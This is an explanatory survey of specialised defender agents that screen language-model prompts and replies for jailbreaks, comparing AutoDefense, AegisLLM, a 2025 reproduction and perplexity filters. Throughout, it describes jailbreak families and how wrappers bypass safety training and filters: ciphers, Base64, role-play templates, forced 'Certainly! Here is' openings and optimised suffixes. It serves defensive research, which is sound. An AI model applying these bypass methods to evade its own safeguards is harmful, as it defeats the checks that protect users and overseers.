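# Specialised defender agents against jailbreaks of large language models

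## What is a jailbreak, and what does a defender agent do?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. One defence leaves the primary model, which answers the user, unchanged and adds defender agents around it. A defender agent is a separate model, or a separately prompted copy of a model, that screens or corrects the primary model's inputs or outputs. Some defender agents are specialised, which means that each performs one step in judging an input or output, or catches one kind of jailbreak.

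*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a restricted prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. A jailbreak therefore combines a harmful request with a wrapper, which is whatever the attacker adds or changes to get the model to answer.

Suppose a publisher trains a model never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. The model refuses when a reader asks outright. The reader then asks for a scene in which two booksellers gossip about the last chapter, and the model writes one that names the murderer. The request is for the murderer's name, and the gossip scene is the wrapper. The same wrapper would work for any other novel, and the reader could have put the same request in a cipher instead. A filter can check for the request by looking for the murderer's name, or for the wrapper by looking for gossiping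 booksellers, but checking for the wrapper will sometimes stop people who only wanted a story about booksellers.

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same method, whatever topic they carry. The main ones are:

- Role play asks the model to speak as a character, or to write a story inside a story, where a refusal would break the fiction.
- Encoded or rearranged text puts the request into a cipher, a rarely used language or a scrambled word order that the model can still decode.
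- Code disguises present the request as a programming task, such as a half-finished program for the model to complete.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm finds by keeping whichever variations make an agreeable answer more likely.
- Many-example prompts fill a long input with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, so that the model continues the pattern.
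- Gradual escalation starts with a harmless message and builds each further message on the model's last reply.

The list is a simplification. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to cover work up to 2026, sorts attacks into six groups by how attackers generate them. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences.

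Some families of attack also stop working sooner than others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks on six models. Three well-known role-play prompts succeeded on 95% to 100% of harmful goals with Vicuna, an older open model, but on at most 1% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a lower rate than plain requests for the same goals. The best disguise attack, which hides the request in a structured format, still succeeded on 98% of goals with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 attempts per goal and the role-play prompts had five, but the extra attempts do not explain the gap, since plain requests with 36 attempts succeeded on only 8% of goals with GPT-4o and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4. Neither model is recent, and Luo and Han report that the attacks scored near zero in pilot runs against the strongest proprietary models.

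### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For instance, the attacker can instruct the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. To check that the agreement in the phrase mattered, they replaced it with "Hello!", and the share of 32 harmful prompts that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%.

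The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not address. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 was capable enough to read the encoded text, and it answered 34% of the harmful prompts in their main Base64 attack. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the text.

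A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. Many defenders are much smaller than the primary model because small models cost less to run, so they may miss harmful requests that the primary model can read.

Their results also show that patching one family of attacks can leave a model open to others. Claude v1.3, which its developer had apparently trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack in the test, but at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 prompts.

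Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the proprietary models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually.

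### Where a defender stands and what it can do

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, say a filter can naturally be placed on the prompt before it reaches the model or on the output afterwards. They also argue, on computational grounds, that external filters alone cannot make a model safe. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, add defences that monitor the primary model's internal signals while it computes. These defences are not separate agents, because they need access to the inside of the model.

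Wang and colleagues also classify defences by how much text they examine at once, from single words to a whole session. Examining the whole session matters because an attacker can escalate gradually, without any single message looking harmful. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) therefore recommends safeguards that track a dialogue and correct it once it starts to drift.

The simplest action is to block the prompt before it reaches the primary model. A defender that checks replies can similarly block a reply by replacing it with a stock refusal. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, also lists milder interventions, such as transforming the prompt or cutting and rewriting parts of the reply.

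Rewriting prompts is an old defence by the field's standards. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the primary model received it. A wrapper that depends on an exact string of characters is unlikely to survive this, and the attack must also get past the paraphrasing model's safety training. Occasionally, ChatGPT answered a harmless prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and the primary model then received the answer as though it were the user's instruction. The paper recommends paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. A user flagged by mistake can then still get a usable answer, which they would not get if the prompt were blocked.

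A defender can also mislead the attacker by returning a useless response that looks like a successful answer. An attacker who refines prompts based on the responses then draws the wrong conclusions about which prompts work. The obvious drawback is that any honest user who receives the decoy is misled too.

The detective novel shows how these positions work together. The reader asks for the gossip scene, with the question about the murderer in cipher.

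1. The defender on the prompt decodes the cipher. It can block the message, or rewrite it as a plain question about the murderer, which the primary model will probably refuse unaided.
2. If this defender cannot decode the cipher, the message goes through and the primary model writes the scene.
3. The defender on the reply receives ordinary prose with the murderer's name in it. The cipher no longer matters, and the defender substitutes a refusal.
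4. Suppose the reader instead asks over ten messages which characters have an alibi. Each reply passes, because none contains the answer. A defender that receives the whole conversation can notice that only one suspect is left.

Wang and colleagues state the condition for success formally. Let P be the prompt, R the reply and G the harmful goal. With a guard on the prompt, a jailbreak succeeds only if

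Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where Assess is the guard's decision and Judge tests whether the reply fulfils the goal. With a guard on the reply, Assess(R) takes the place of Assess(P). With several guards in a row, every one of them has to allow the exchange.

The condition covers only text. Language models increasingly also act, by running programs or sending messages, and a filter on the final reply cannot stop an action the model has already taken. Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a filter had blocked the final reply.

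### Two meanings of "specialised"

Papers use "specialised" in two senses when describing defenders. The first is role specialisation, in which each defender does one step of the judgement. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, an "intention analyser" receives a model's output and infers three prompts that could have produced it. Another agent can then judge the inferred prompts without the jailbreak wrapper. AutoDefense, a system that screens replies with several cooperating agents, divides the judgement in a similar way.

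In family specialisation, each defender is built to catch one jailbreak family, for instance as a classifier trained only on that family. Such a system may need a router to decide which defender handles each input. Some defences specialise unintentionally, such as the perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches optimised suffixes because they read as gibberish, but Wang and colleagues note that it is limited to attacks of that kind, since role-play prompts are fluent.

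A general guard is a single classifier or model that judges whether content is harmful, regardless of the jailbreak method. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) cites Llama Guard and GuardReasoner, two separate language models that classify whether a request is safe. For the detective novel, a general guard would check whether a text reveals the murderer. A family-specialised system would have one defender for gossip scenes and another for ciphers. A role-specialised system would have one agent work out what the reader wants to know and another decide whether the publisher allows it.

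These designs should fail in different cases. A defender that recognises a wrapper can stop it even when the harmful topic is new, but it may miss a new wrapper. A general guard does not rely on a list of wrappers that can become outdated, but it has to detect the harmful request inside any wrapper. Role specialisation does not rely on a list of families either, but it needs several model calls for each verdict.

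Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) made an early case for defending the whole system in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They ask whether engineers can build secure systems around language models that are not themselves robust, for example by filtering outputs and preprocessing inputs. They also ask whether robustness against one type of jailbreak transfers to others. Their discussion of jailbreaks does not propose a separate defender for each family, and the idea of specialisation came from other work. The "watchdog" agents they mention elsewhere are meant to detect collusion between AI agents.

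### Measuring success and error

Three rates recur in the experiments. The invented counts below are for a system with one defender, on the prompt.

| | Defender blocks | Defender allows, model refuses | Defender allows, model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Acceptable requests | 6 | 4 | 190 | 200 |

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that end in a harmful reply reaching the user. If all eight answered attempts produced harmful replies, this rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%. The miss rate, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate, is the share of harmful items that the defender lets through. Here it is 12 plus 8 out of 100, or 20%. It is higher than the attack success rate because the primary model refuses some of what the defender misses. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests or replies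 that the defender blocks, here 6 out of 200, or 3%.

An attack success rate of 8% does not measure how much the defender contributed, because the primary model might have refused most of those 80 blocked prompts anyway. Mia and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the gain over the undefended model. Even a low false refusal rate can block many acceptable requests, because they vastly outnumber jailbreaks in ordinary use. If 100 requests in 100,000 were jailbreaks, this defender would stop 80 of them along with about 3,000 acceptable requests. Luo and Han measured false refusal rates between 1.2% and 8.0% for their recommended combinations of defences on 250 harmless prompts. Those prompts were designed to resemble harmful requests, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card, so the rate on everyday traffic is probably lower.

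Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an attacker tries each of ten harmful goals five times and succeeds once per goal, the success rate is 20% per attempt but 100% per goal. When Luo and Han sent harmful requests to Vicuna with no wrapper, 58% of goals succeeded at least once within five attempts, and 98% within eighty. These rates apply only to the attacks tested. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) points out that a defence's score against one attack is an upper bound on its real strength, since a better attack may exist.

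Someone also has to decide which replies count as harmful. One method that takes little compute is to search for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a keyword judge that counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 such phrases, is at least ten characters long and does not begin with an error or blocking message from the provider. The alternative is to ask another language model whether the reply complies with the request. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model judge that counts evasive or incoherent replies as failed attacks even when they contain no refusal phrase.

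*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) documents that the two methods can disagree in both directions. In an invented set of ten replies, five are plain refusals, one gives the harmful content in full and then adds a warning that contains a refusal phrase, two give the harmful content with no warning, and two ramble off topic. The keyword judge counts four successes: the two unwarned answers and the two rambling ones. A model judge that makes no mistakes counts the three replies with harmful content. The totals are close, but only because the keyword judge's three errors partly cancel out.

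Model judges make mistakes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with the consensus of human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five of its errors were safe replies that it counted as compliant, so it overstated the attacks' success. The human raters agreed with each other about compliance only 89% of the time.

The choice of judge can favour one kind of defender over another. A keyword judge always passes a defender that substitutes a stock refusal. If a defender misleads the attacker instead, its decoys contain no refusal phrase, so the judge counts them as successful attacks. Human labelling might not correct this. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, but they counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate.

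## Does splitting the judgement among several agents help?

A defender that screens replies has to work out what a reply is for, what request probably produced it, and whether it breaks the rules. In *AutoDefense*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave these steps to separate agents. They wanted small, cheap models to protect large ones, but small models often fail to follow long instructions. A small model that skips parts of one long task might still manage three short ones.

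### How AutoDefense screens a reply

AutoDefense receives only the primary model's reply, such as a scene in which two booksellers gossip about a detective novel and name the murderer.

1. An input agent places the scene in a template together with the rules. Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's usage policies. The publisher would use its ban on revealing the murderer.
2. An intention analyser describes what the text does, which is to tell the reader who committed the murder.
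3. A prompt analyser suggests three requests that could have led to the text, such as "Who is the murderer?"
4. A judge considers both analyses and declares the text valid or invalid.
5. An output agent sends a valid reply to the user and replaces an invalid one with a stock refusal.

A coordinator calls the two analysers and the judge in a fixed order, giving each a short instruction and the earlier messages. Each agent also has its own standing instructions, with a worked example, which the other agents do not receive. In a two-agent version, one analyser does steps 2 and 3. In a one-agent version, a single model does steps 2 to 4 in one pass, writing out its reasoning before the verdict (chain of thought).

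None of the agents receives the user's prompt, because a jailbreak that works on the primary model might also work on a defender. Zeng and colleagues observed that wrappers consist mostly of instructions, such as a ban on apologising, whereas the reply contains the answer itself. An agent can therefore guess the question from the reply, usually without the wrapper. They expected the bare question to trigger the defender's own safety training. Their figures for GPT-3.5, which they used as the primary model, make this plausible. It gave harmful answers to 2.82% of the test questions without a wrapper and 55.74% with the most effective one.

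The agents did not always do their assigned tasks. In one run shown in the paper, the analyser received a text explaining how to forge an identity document and refused to analyse it. The judge still correctly ruled the text invalid, but if the analyser refused to discuss a harmless text, the judge could be led to rule that invalid too.

Even when the agents don't see the prompt, an attacker can still influence them through the reply, because a wrapper can dictate its form. For example, an attacker could make the primary model open with a refusal but then name the murderer.

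### What the 2024 tests found

Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 390 harmful questions in a prompt that banned common refusal words and required the reply to begin with "Certainly! Here is". They collected five replies to each question, 1,950 in total. To measure false refusals, they also ran the defence on replies to 1,000 ordinary instructions. A keyword search picked out clear refusals, and GPT-4 graded the rest.

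Without a defence, the attack success rate was 55.74%. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, reduced it to 7.95%. A single agent on the same model reduced it to 9.44%, achieving 97% of the three-agent reduction. In the same test, the rate was 21.28% with Llama Guard when it received both the prompt and the reply, and 43.64% with Self Defense, in which a model checks whether a reply is harmful.

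Self Defense also uses a single judge, but Zeng and colleagues' single agent outperforms it by 34 percentage points. They attribute this advantage to the step-by-step analysis they require of the agent. Adding two more agents gained another 1.5 points. The instructions seem to matter far more than the number of agents, although the results of two separately designed defences can differ for other reasons too.

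The effect of extra agents also varied with the model that ran them. All figures below are percentages, with GPT-3.5 as the primary model.

| Model running the agents | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False refusals, one agent | False refusals, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44 | 13.95 | 4.44 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87 | 3.13 | 17.16 | 37.32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44 | 7.95 | 9.24 | 6.76 |
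| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69 | 6.05 | 3.00 | 13.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31 | 22.82 | 3.98 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.59 | 12.77 | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33 | 22.31 | 37.84 | 2.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00 | 26.15 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31 | 23.59 | 2.40 | 1.64 |

Splitting the judgement among three agents lowered the attack success rate for four models and raised it for five. Only LLaMA-2-13B, which produced the headline result, and Vicuna-33B let through fewer attacks and also blocked fewer ordinary replies. For the other seven models, one error rate fell and the other rose. Three GPT-3.5 agents blocked fewer ordinary replies but let through nearly twice as many attacks. Three LLaMA-2-7B agents let through fewer attacks but blocked more ordinary replies, over a third of them.

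For those seven models, the extra agents may simply have made the defence stricter or more lenient, which a developer can also do with a single judge by rewording its instructions. A fair test would adjust both designs to the same false refusal rate and then compare their attack success rates.

Zeng and colleagues accept that one agent is enough to keep the attack success rate low with models that follow instructions well, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B. AG2's *AutoDefense*, a summary of the work for software developers, claims that extra agents generally improve the defence, especially with LLaMA-2 models. Outside the LLaMA-2 family, however, three agents lowered the attack success rate for only one model in six.

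The choice of model could matter more than the number of agents. Three Vicuna-13B agents let through more than three times as many attacks as three LLaMA-2-13B agents, although the two models are the same size. Vicuna's developers put little emphasis on safety when they trained it. In one example, GPT-3.5 had written jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair. The Vicuna agents called the jokes light-hearted and passed them. The LLaMA-2 analyser noted that they might demean disabled people, and the judge blocked them. Giving the Vicuna agents the same roles did not make up for what the model failed to recognise.

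Two tests used other primary models, again with defenders running on small LLaMA-2 models. The success rate of attacks using the same wrapper on Mixtral fell from 40.77% to 10.31% with one agent, 11.28% with two and 9.84% with three. The reported variation in the one-agent result was ±1.48 points, larger than the difference between one agent and three. Against a role-play wrapper on Vicuna-13B, all three versions reduced the rate from 64.87% to just over 5%. However, three agents gave more consistent results in both tests.

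The paper's best argument for separate agents is that they stop a small model from skipping steps in its reasoning. In one example, GPT-3.5 had recommended five well-known stocks, which the test counted as a harmful reply, though that label is debatable. A single LLaMA-2-13B agent wrote two sentences of analysis and allowed the reply. Three agents wrote several paragraphs, concluded that investment advice without a licence was illegal, and blocked it. Average screening time rose from 2.81 seconds with one agent to 6.95 with three, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the single agent's speed to its tendency to skip reasoning. The benefit may therefore come from the extra reasoning, in which case a single model that reasoned for longer might do as well.

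### Adding a different model to the team

Three LLaMA-2-7B agents blocked 37.32% of ordinary replies, so Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard as a fourth agent. Llama Guard works better when it has the prompt as well as the reply, but in AutoDefense the agents don't receive the prompt. The researchers therefore paired the reply with each of the prompt analyser's guesses at the prompt and ran Llama Guard on each pair. If it classified none of the pairs as unsafe, the fourth agent reported to the judge that the reply was safe, and the judge considered this report alongside the other analyses.

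The four-agent team had a false refusal rate of 6.80% and an attack success rate of 11.08%. A single LLaMA-2-7B agent had almost the same attack success rate, 10.87%, but a false refusal rate of 17.16%, so the team blocked fewer than half as many ordinary replies for roughly the same protection. The comparison with the three-agent team is less informative. The false refusal rate fell when the team grew from three agents to four, but the attack success rate rose from 3.13%, so the change could be just another move towards leniency.

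This is better evidence for a team than the headline result, but it is unclear whether the division of roles explains it. Llama Guard is a separately trained classifier, so it may correct mistakes that several copies of one model would share. Giving its verdict to a single LLaMA-2-7B judge would have shown how much the other agents contributed.

### The 2025 reproduction

Wit and Pang repeated the experiment with more wrappers in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*. They collected 390 replies from GPT-3.5 for each of three templates:

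- The original template is the one from AutoDefense, with its banned words and compulsory opening.
- BetterDan asks the model to play a foul-mouthed character who has no rules.
- JB tells the model that it is a prisoner who can earn its freedom by answering. It asks for two answers in one reply, first the normal assistant's and then the prisoner's.

The defender agents also ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1, a stronger model that costs up to ten times as much to run, provided the correct answers by reading each prompt and reply and labelling the reply as harmful or acceptable. By its labels, the attack succeeded in 190 of 390 cases with the original template, 116 with BetterDan and 215 with JB.

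The paper's terms are easy to misread. In security work a "positive" is usually a detected attack, but Wit and Pang use the word for an acceptable reply. Their false positives (FP) are harmful replies that the defence let through, and their false negatives (FN) are acceptable replies that it blocked. With TP for acceptable replies passed and TN for harmful replies blocked, the two error rates are

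miss rate = FP / (FP + TN) and false refusal rate = FN / (FN + TP).

With three agents and the JB template, the miss rate is 139 / (139 + 76), or 64.7%, and the false refusal rate is 19 / (19 + 156), or 10.9%. The following table gives both rates for every combination, calculated the same way.

| Template | Agents | Harmful replies let through | Miss rate | Acceptable replies blocked | False refusal rate |
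|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 2.6% | 27 of 200 | 13.5% |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 18.9% | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 21.6% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 4.3% | 200 of 274 | 73.0% |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 25.0% | 26 of 274 | 9.5% |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 26.7% | 3 of 274 | 1.1% |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 2.8% | 110 of 175 | 62.9% |
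| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 38.1% | 40 of 175 | 22.9% |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 64.7% | 19 of 175 | 10.9% |

With each added agent, the defence let through more harmful replies and blocked fewer acceptable ones. Across all three templates, the miss rate rose from 3% with one agent to 28% with two and 40% with three, while the false refusal rate fell from 52% to 11% and then to 4%.

The abstract nevertheless states that multi-agent systems increase resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives. Under the paper's definitions, fewer false negatives means that the defence blocks fewer acceptable replies, which makes the system more usable but not more resistant. The claim about resistance is true only in comparison with no defence. Three agents reduced the attack success rate of the JB template from 55.1% to 35.6%, but one agent reduced it to 1.5%.

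Wit and Pang are more careful in the body of the paper. They say that letting harmful content through is the more serious error, and they consider extra agents justified only for BetterDan. But their discussion also wrongly says that precision rises with the number of agents. Precision, the share of passed replies that are acceptable, falls for all three templates. With JB it drops from 0.92 to 0.53.

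To weigh the two kinds of error together, they use a score called P4, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if "positive" and "negative" swap meanings:

P4 = (4 × TP × TN) / (4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN) × (FP + FN)).

By this score, three agents are best for BetterDan, two for JB and one for the original template. Someone deploying a defence cannot choose the number of agents this way, because they do not know which wrapper the next user will send. P4 also does not give extra weight to harmful replies that get through, although Wit and Pang regard them as the worse error.

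The false refusal rates in this experiment are a poor guide to what ordinary users would experience. The questions all came from a list of harmful ones, so many of the acceptable replies were presumably refusals already, and blocking a refusal only replaces it with another. When Zeng and colleagues tested replies to ordinary instructions, a single GPT-3.5 agent blocked 4.44% of the replies.

The two papers frame their results differently, but both found that adding agents raised the attack success rate with GPT-3.5. In the AutoDefense experiments, the rate rose from 7.44% with one agent to 12.87% with two and 13.95% with three. The reproduction also found an increase on the same template, and its results on the other two templates showed that the increase can be much larger.

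### Did dividing the work lose context?

Wit and Pang suggest that when the task is split, no agent assesses the reply as a whole. Some of their misclassified examples fit this explanation. In several JB replies, the model refused in the assistant's half and agreed to help in the prisoner's half. Two agents passed a reply of this kind that outlined how to make an illegal drug, and Wit and Pang attribute the error to the refusal at the start. An analyser that summarises such a reply may keep the refusal and drop the rest.

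If passing the reply from agent to agent loses information, the loss should be worst when the two halves of the reply contradict each other. The change from two agents to three is also consistent with this. The number of harmful replies let through rose from 82 to 139 for JB, but hardly changed for BetterDan (29 to 31) or the original template (36 to 41).

However, in the prompts that Wit and Pang print, the coordinator gives the judge the full reply again along with the analyses. If the judge missed the harmful half, a more precise explanation would be that it relied too heavily on the analysers' summaries.

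Lost context also cannot explain the single agent's errors. That agent let six harmful JB replies through, and both teams let five of the same six through. Two of the five were factual answers, one about programming languages used for malware and the other about how criminals avoid surveillance. The single agent, the two-agent team and the three-agent team all described these answers as informative. They identified the topics correctly but did not classify the information as harmful, as GPT-4.1 did.

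The single agent's instructions differed from the teams' in ways that could account for much of the gap. It had to give its verdict before its explanation, and because a language model writes its text in order, the explanation could not influence the verdict. The single agent also had no list of rules for deciding whether a text was suitable to show a user, whereas the judges in the teams applied three specific rules about illegal activity and harm. A reply full of swearing might be unsuitable without breaking any of those rules. This may be why the single agent blocked 200 acceptable replies to BetterDan, a template that demands swearing in every sentence.

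The teams' analysers had instructions to describe the text fairly and without judgement. This encourages a charitable reading, which the judge may then adopt. That would explain why the teams blocked harmless text less often. The three-agent team passed a list of violent film scenes and some cautious advice about speculative investments, both of which the single agent and the two-agent team had blocked.

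Between the one-agent and two-agent versions, all these instructions changed at once and the number of harmful replies let through jumped for every template, from 16 to 147 in total. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a second agent from the effect of new instructions. The AutoDefense figures for GPT-3.5 are a better test, because the single agent there also reasoned before its verdict. Two agents still let through more attacks than one there, so splitting the work probably did make GPT-3.5 more lenient, though by much less than the reproduction suggests.

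Some of the labels are doubtful too. Wit and Pang think GPT-4.1 was wrong to accept a reply that listed pornography sites. They also call one of the JB errors debatable, because the reply described counterfeiting only in general terms and repeatedly warned against it. If GPT-4.1 labelled many such replies as harmful, the results understate how well the three-agent team did, because it passed the most borderline text.

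### AegisLLM's division of roles

Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisLLM*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, divided the work differently. Their roles cover the whole path from prompt to reply:

- The orchestrator reads the user's prompt and classifies it as safe or unsafe.
- The responder answers prompts that the orchestrator considers safe. It is the primary model.
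- The evaluator checks the answer before the user receives it. If it flags a problem, the orchestrator reconsiders the prompt with the flag in view.
- The deflector answers in place of the responder when the orchestrator considers a prompt unsafe.

The paper illustrates this with a system whose operator has restricted information about cyberattacks. A user asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident, and the orchestrator passes the question, which looks harmless. The responder then explains, stage by stage, how attackers proceed. The evaluator flags the explanation, the orchestrator changes its classification, and the deflector refuses.

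In AegisLLM, only the orchestrator and the evaluator make judgements. The deflector used in the experiments was a few lines of code that returned a stock refusal, or a random letter if the question was multiple choice. AegisLLM is therefore more like a prompt guard combined with a reply guard than like AutoDefense, in which several agents contribute to one verdict. Unlike AutoDefense's agents, the orchestrator reads the jailbreak prompt, so the prompt's wrapper can influence the orchestrator directly.

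Cai and colleagues also automated the writing of the agents' instructions. They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The state is an agent's current prompt and performance, an action is an edit to the instructions or worked examples, and the reward depends on how accurately the agent classifies labelled cases. In practice, they used Bayesian optimisation, which searches by using earlier scores to choose what to try next. The underlying model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

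For the jailbreak tests, they took 50 prompts from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and 50 from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They used a fifth of these to improve the agents' prompts, optimising the orchestrator and the evaluator separately, and the rest to validate the results. The table gives their main results with Llama-3-8B, another small Meta model. A grading model assigns the StrongREJECT score, and a lower score means the defence resisted the attacks better.

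| Defence | StrongREJECT score | Harmless prompts fully answered | Harmless prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Self-Examination | 0.030 | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |

AegisLLM halved the attack score and refused harmless prompts only slightly more often than the undefended model. It also answered slightly more of them in full, probably because of how the responder was prompted or by chance, since screening alone cannot make a model more willing to answer.

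Self-Examination, in which one model checks the reply for harm, is the closest method here to a single judge. (Zeng and colleagues tested the same method under the name Self Defense.) It resisted attacks slightly better than AegisLLM but refused almost half of the harmless prompts. AegisLLM's agents used instructions tuned on samples from both benchmarks, while Self-Examination used predefined ones. AegisLLM's advantage on harmless prompts could therefore come from the tuning. Testing this would require tuning the single judge on the same samples.

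Their ablation study, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution, suggests that tuning the prompts makes a large difference even when the agents' roles stay fixed. It compared optimised with unoptimised prompts on a related task, in which the system must withhold hazardous knowledge. With Llama-3-8B, optimisation raised the share of restricted questions that the system flagged from 74.0% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of general-knowledge questions flagged by mistake from 5.4% to 8.3%. With GPT-4o, the share of restricted questions flagged rose from 68.1% to 89.6%.

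Cai and colleagues also tested how quickly the system adapts. They chose the 15 StrongREJECT attacks that worked best on the base model and optimised the system's prompts on five examples each of 5, 10 or all 15 of them. The system then refused 60.7%, 67.0% and 73.0% of attack prompts across all 15 attacks. False refusals on PHTest rose only from 8.7% to 10.3%. Some protection evidently extended to attacks outside the examples, since 60.7% is too high to come from five attacks alone. The test does not measure how much the examples helped, because there is no result for the same system without them.

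### What a team adds to one good judge

Better evidence for splitting the judgement comes from the grading of experiments. Mia and colleagues compared methods of deciding whether a jailbreak had succeeded, and a multi-agent judge came closest to human labels. Its estimate of the attack success rate differed from the human figure by 0.34%, compared with 11.66% for a single prompt that asked for a yes-or-no verdict. Single judges tended to misjudge replies with superficial cues, such as opening with "sure", and replies that put harmful content in a fictional setting. Llama Guard, a single classifier, was as consistent in its labels as the multi-agent judge. The multi-agent judge also costs more, and Mia and colleagues question whether all its cross-checking is necessary.

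In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic and a defender argue about a reply under shared criteria, and a judge decides. This arrangement agreed with human labels more often than single prompts on comparable small models did, and it also outperformed earlier multi-agent judges. Opposing roles may help with the weakness that Wit and Pang found, because the critic's role, unlike those of AutoDefense's analysers, gives it a reason to point out the harmful half of a reply that begins with a refusal.

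These systems grade replies after an experiment has finished, so they can run slowly, and attackers gain nothing by deceiving them. A live defender has to work quickly, and users can adjust a wrapper until the reply passes. The results for graders justify testing opposing roles in a live defence, but they do not show that such a defence would work.

For live defence, splitting the judgement among specialised agents has a small benefit over one well-prompted judge, and the benefit depends on the model. Separate agents can make a small model complete reasoning that it would otherwise skip, which led to slightly fewer missed attacks and false refusals with LLaMA-2-13B. The same division let more attacks through with GPT-3.5, which follows instructions better. The larger improvements came from requiring an analysis before the verdict, tuning the instructions, and adding a separately trained classifier.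 A developer can do all of these with a single judge, or with one judge and one classifier. Later studies use AutoDefense and AegisLLM as baselines for defenders that learn from attacks, but no study has yet compared a team with a single judge using the same rules, the same amount of reasoning and the same false refusal rate.

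## How is a separate defender built for each jailbreak family?

To build a defender for one jailbreak family, a developer needs a feature that the family's jailbreaks share and ordinary prompts lack. For some wrappers, a simple calculation can detect this feature. Otherwise, the developer can collect examples of the family and train a classifier on them.

### Perplexity filters for optimised suffixes

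Optimised suffixes leave the clearest trace, the improbable text that a perplexity filter detects. The filter's language model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter calculates

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

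Because the filter averages over the whole prompt, a long fluent passage can hide a short suffix. If a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately, such as ten tokens at a time. Any stretch inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 5,000.

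In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both versions on suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search algorithm. The plain filter missed at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter missed none. However, the windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% when Guanaco calculated the probabilities. The paper describes rejecting one user query in ten as "untenable".

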